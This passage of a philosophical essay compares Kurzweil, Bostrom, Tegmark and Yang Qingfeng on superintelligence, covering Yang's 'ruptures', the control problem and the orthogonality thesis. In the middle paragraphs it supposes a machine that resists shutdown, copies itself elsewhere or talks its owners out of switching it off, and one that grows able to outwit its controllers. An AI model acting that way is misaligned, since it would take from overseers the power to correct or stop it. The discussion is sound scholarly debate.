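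If people merged with machines and became the superintelligence themselves, they would have less reason to fear it. But if AI is the quicker route, as Bostrom thinks, merging would come too late to help. Tegmark is more open to merging, and his glossary includes the cyborg, a "human-machine hybrid". The glossary defines "singularity" simply as an intelligence explosion, so a reader who learned the word from SeanCheney's notes would see no mention of merging in the definition.

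The third difference matters most for safety. Kurzweil welcomes the singularity, while Bostrom considers catastrophe a plausible default unless people solve the control problem first. Tegmark treats no outcome as the default. SeanCheney copied out his statement that "our choices can potentially affect the entire future of life", which would make little sense if the curve already determined the outcome.

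### Yang Qingfeng and the continuous path

In his 2025 paper, Yang Qingfeng disputes the idea that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous path, an assumption he finds behind much talk of superintelligence. He compares the development of AI to a cracked rock that has not yet broken apart, and names three ruptures. In the technological rupture, AI changes from a tool to an agent. In the philosophical rupture, machines become knowers in their own right. The ontological rupture affects what it means to exist as a human being once another kind of being shares the world.

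Yang's example of the first rupture is RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot system that learned from both robot and web data and could work out which nearby object would serve as an improvised hammer. He sees this as the beginnings of a subject. The example is too weak for his argument, because a person gave the robot its task and it found a clever way to do it, as a very good tool would. His thought experiment about switching a machine off is better. People can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation, but an agent facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk its owners out of it.

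Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any rupture. His machine resists being switched off because it could not achieve its goal if it were off, and this requires neither fear nor a new kind of being. A continuous rise in ability can also have sudden consequences. A machine could improve in small steps until one of them made it able to outwit the people controlling it, and to them that step would look like a break. Yang's argument works better against those who expect AI to remain a steadily improving tool, a view Bostrom also rejects.

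Yang and Bostrom disagree about what to do. Other Chinese philosophers, among them Zhao Tingyang, call the effect of AI an "upgrading of being". Yang thinks "upgrading" still suggests continuity and prefers a "leap of being", a phrase he bases on Kierkegaard's account of Abraham's leap of faith. He writes that people give today's AI conditional trust, but faced with a superintelligence they may have only unconditional trust left. He also hopes for a kind of contract between humans and machines, because he thinks neither is by nature harmful to the other and both develop better together, and he suggests that a superintelligence would regard humanity as its highest end. Bostrom wants the work on control done before a superintelligence exists, so that nobody has to rely on such trust.

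Yang's hope comes close to a common objection to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that its goal was foolish. An advocate of this objection could say that a superintelligence would understand human ethics better than any philosopher, and would know that nobody wants the earth turned into paperclips. The American computer scientist Ernest Davis takes a different approach in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), disputing Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to build into such a machine.

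Bostrom would agree that the machine would know this, but under the orthogonality thesis it could understand that its makers had made a mistake and still go on collecting. Calling its goal foolish means judging it by some other goal, which the machine may not have. However, the thesis shows only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, not how often developers would produce one. Training on a vast amount of human writing might give a system humane goals more readily than Bostrom expected in 2014. Developers would still have to check that the training had worked, and Yang offers no way to do that. He describes his paper as philosophical speculation about future possibilities, and he does not set out to prove that superintelligence can exist.
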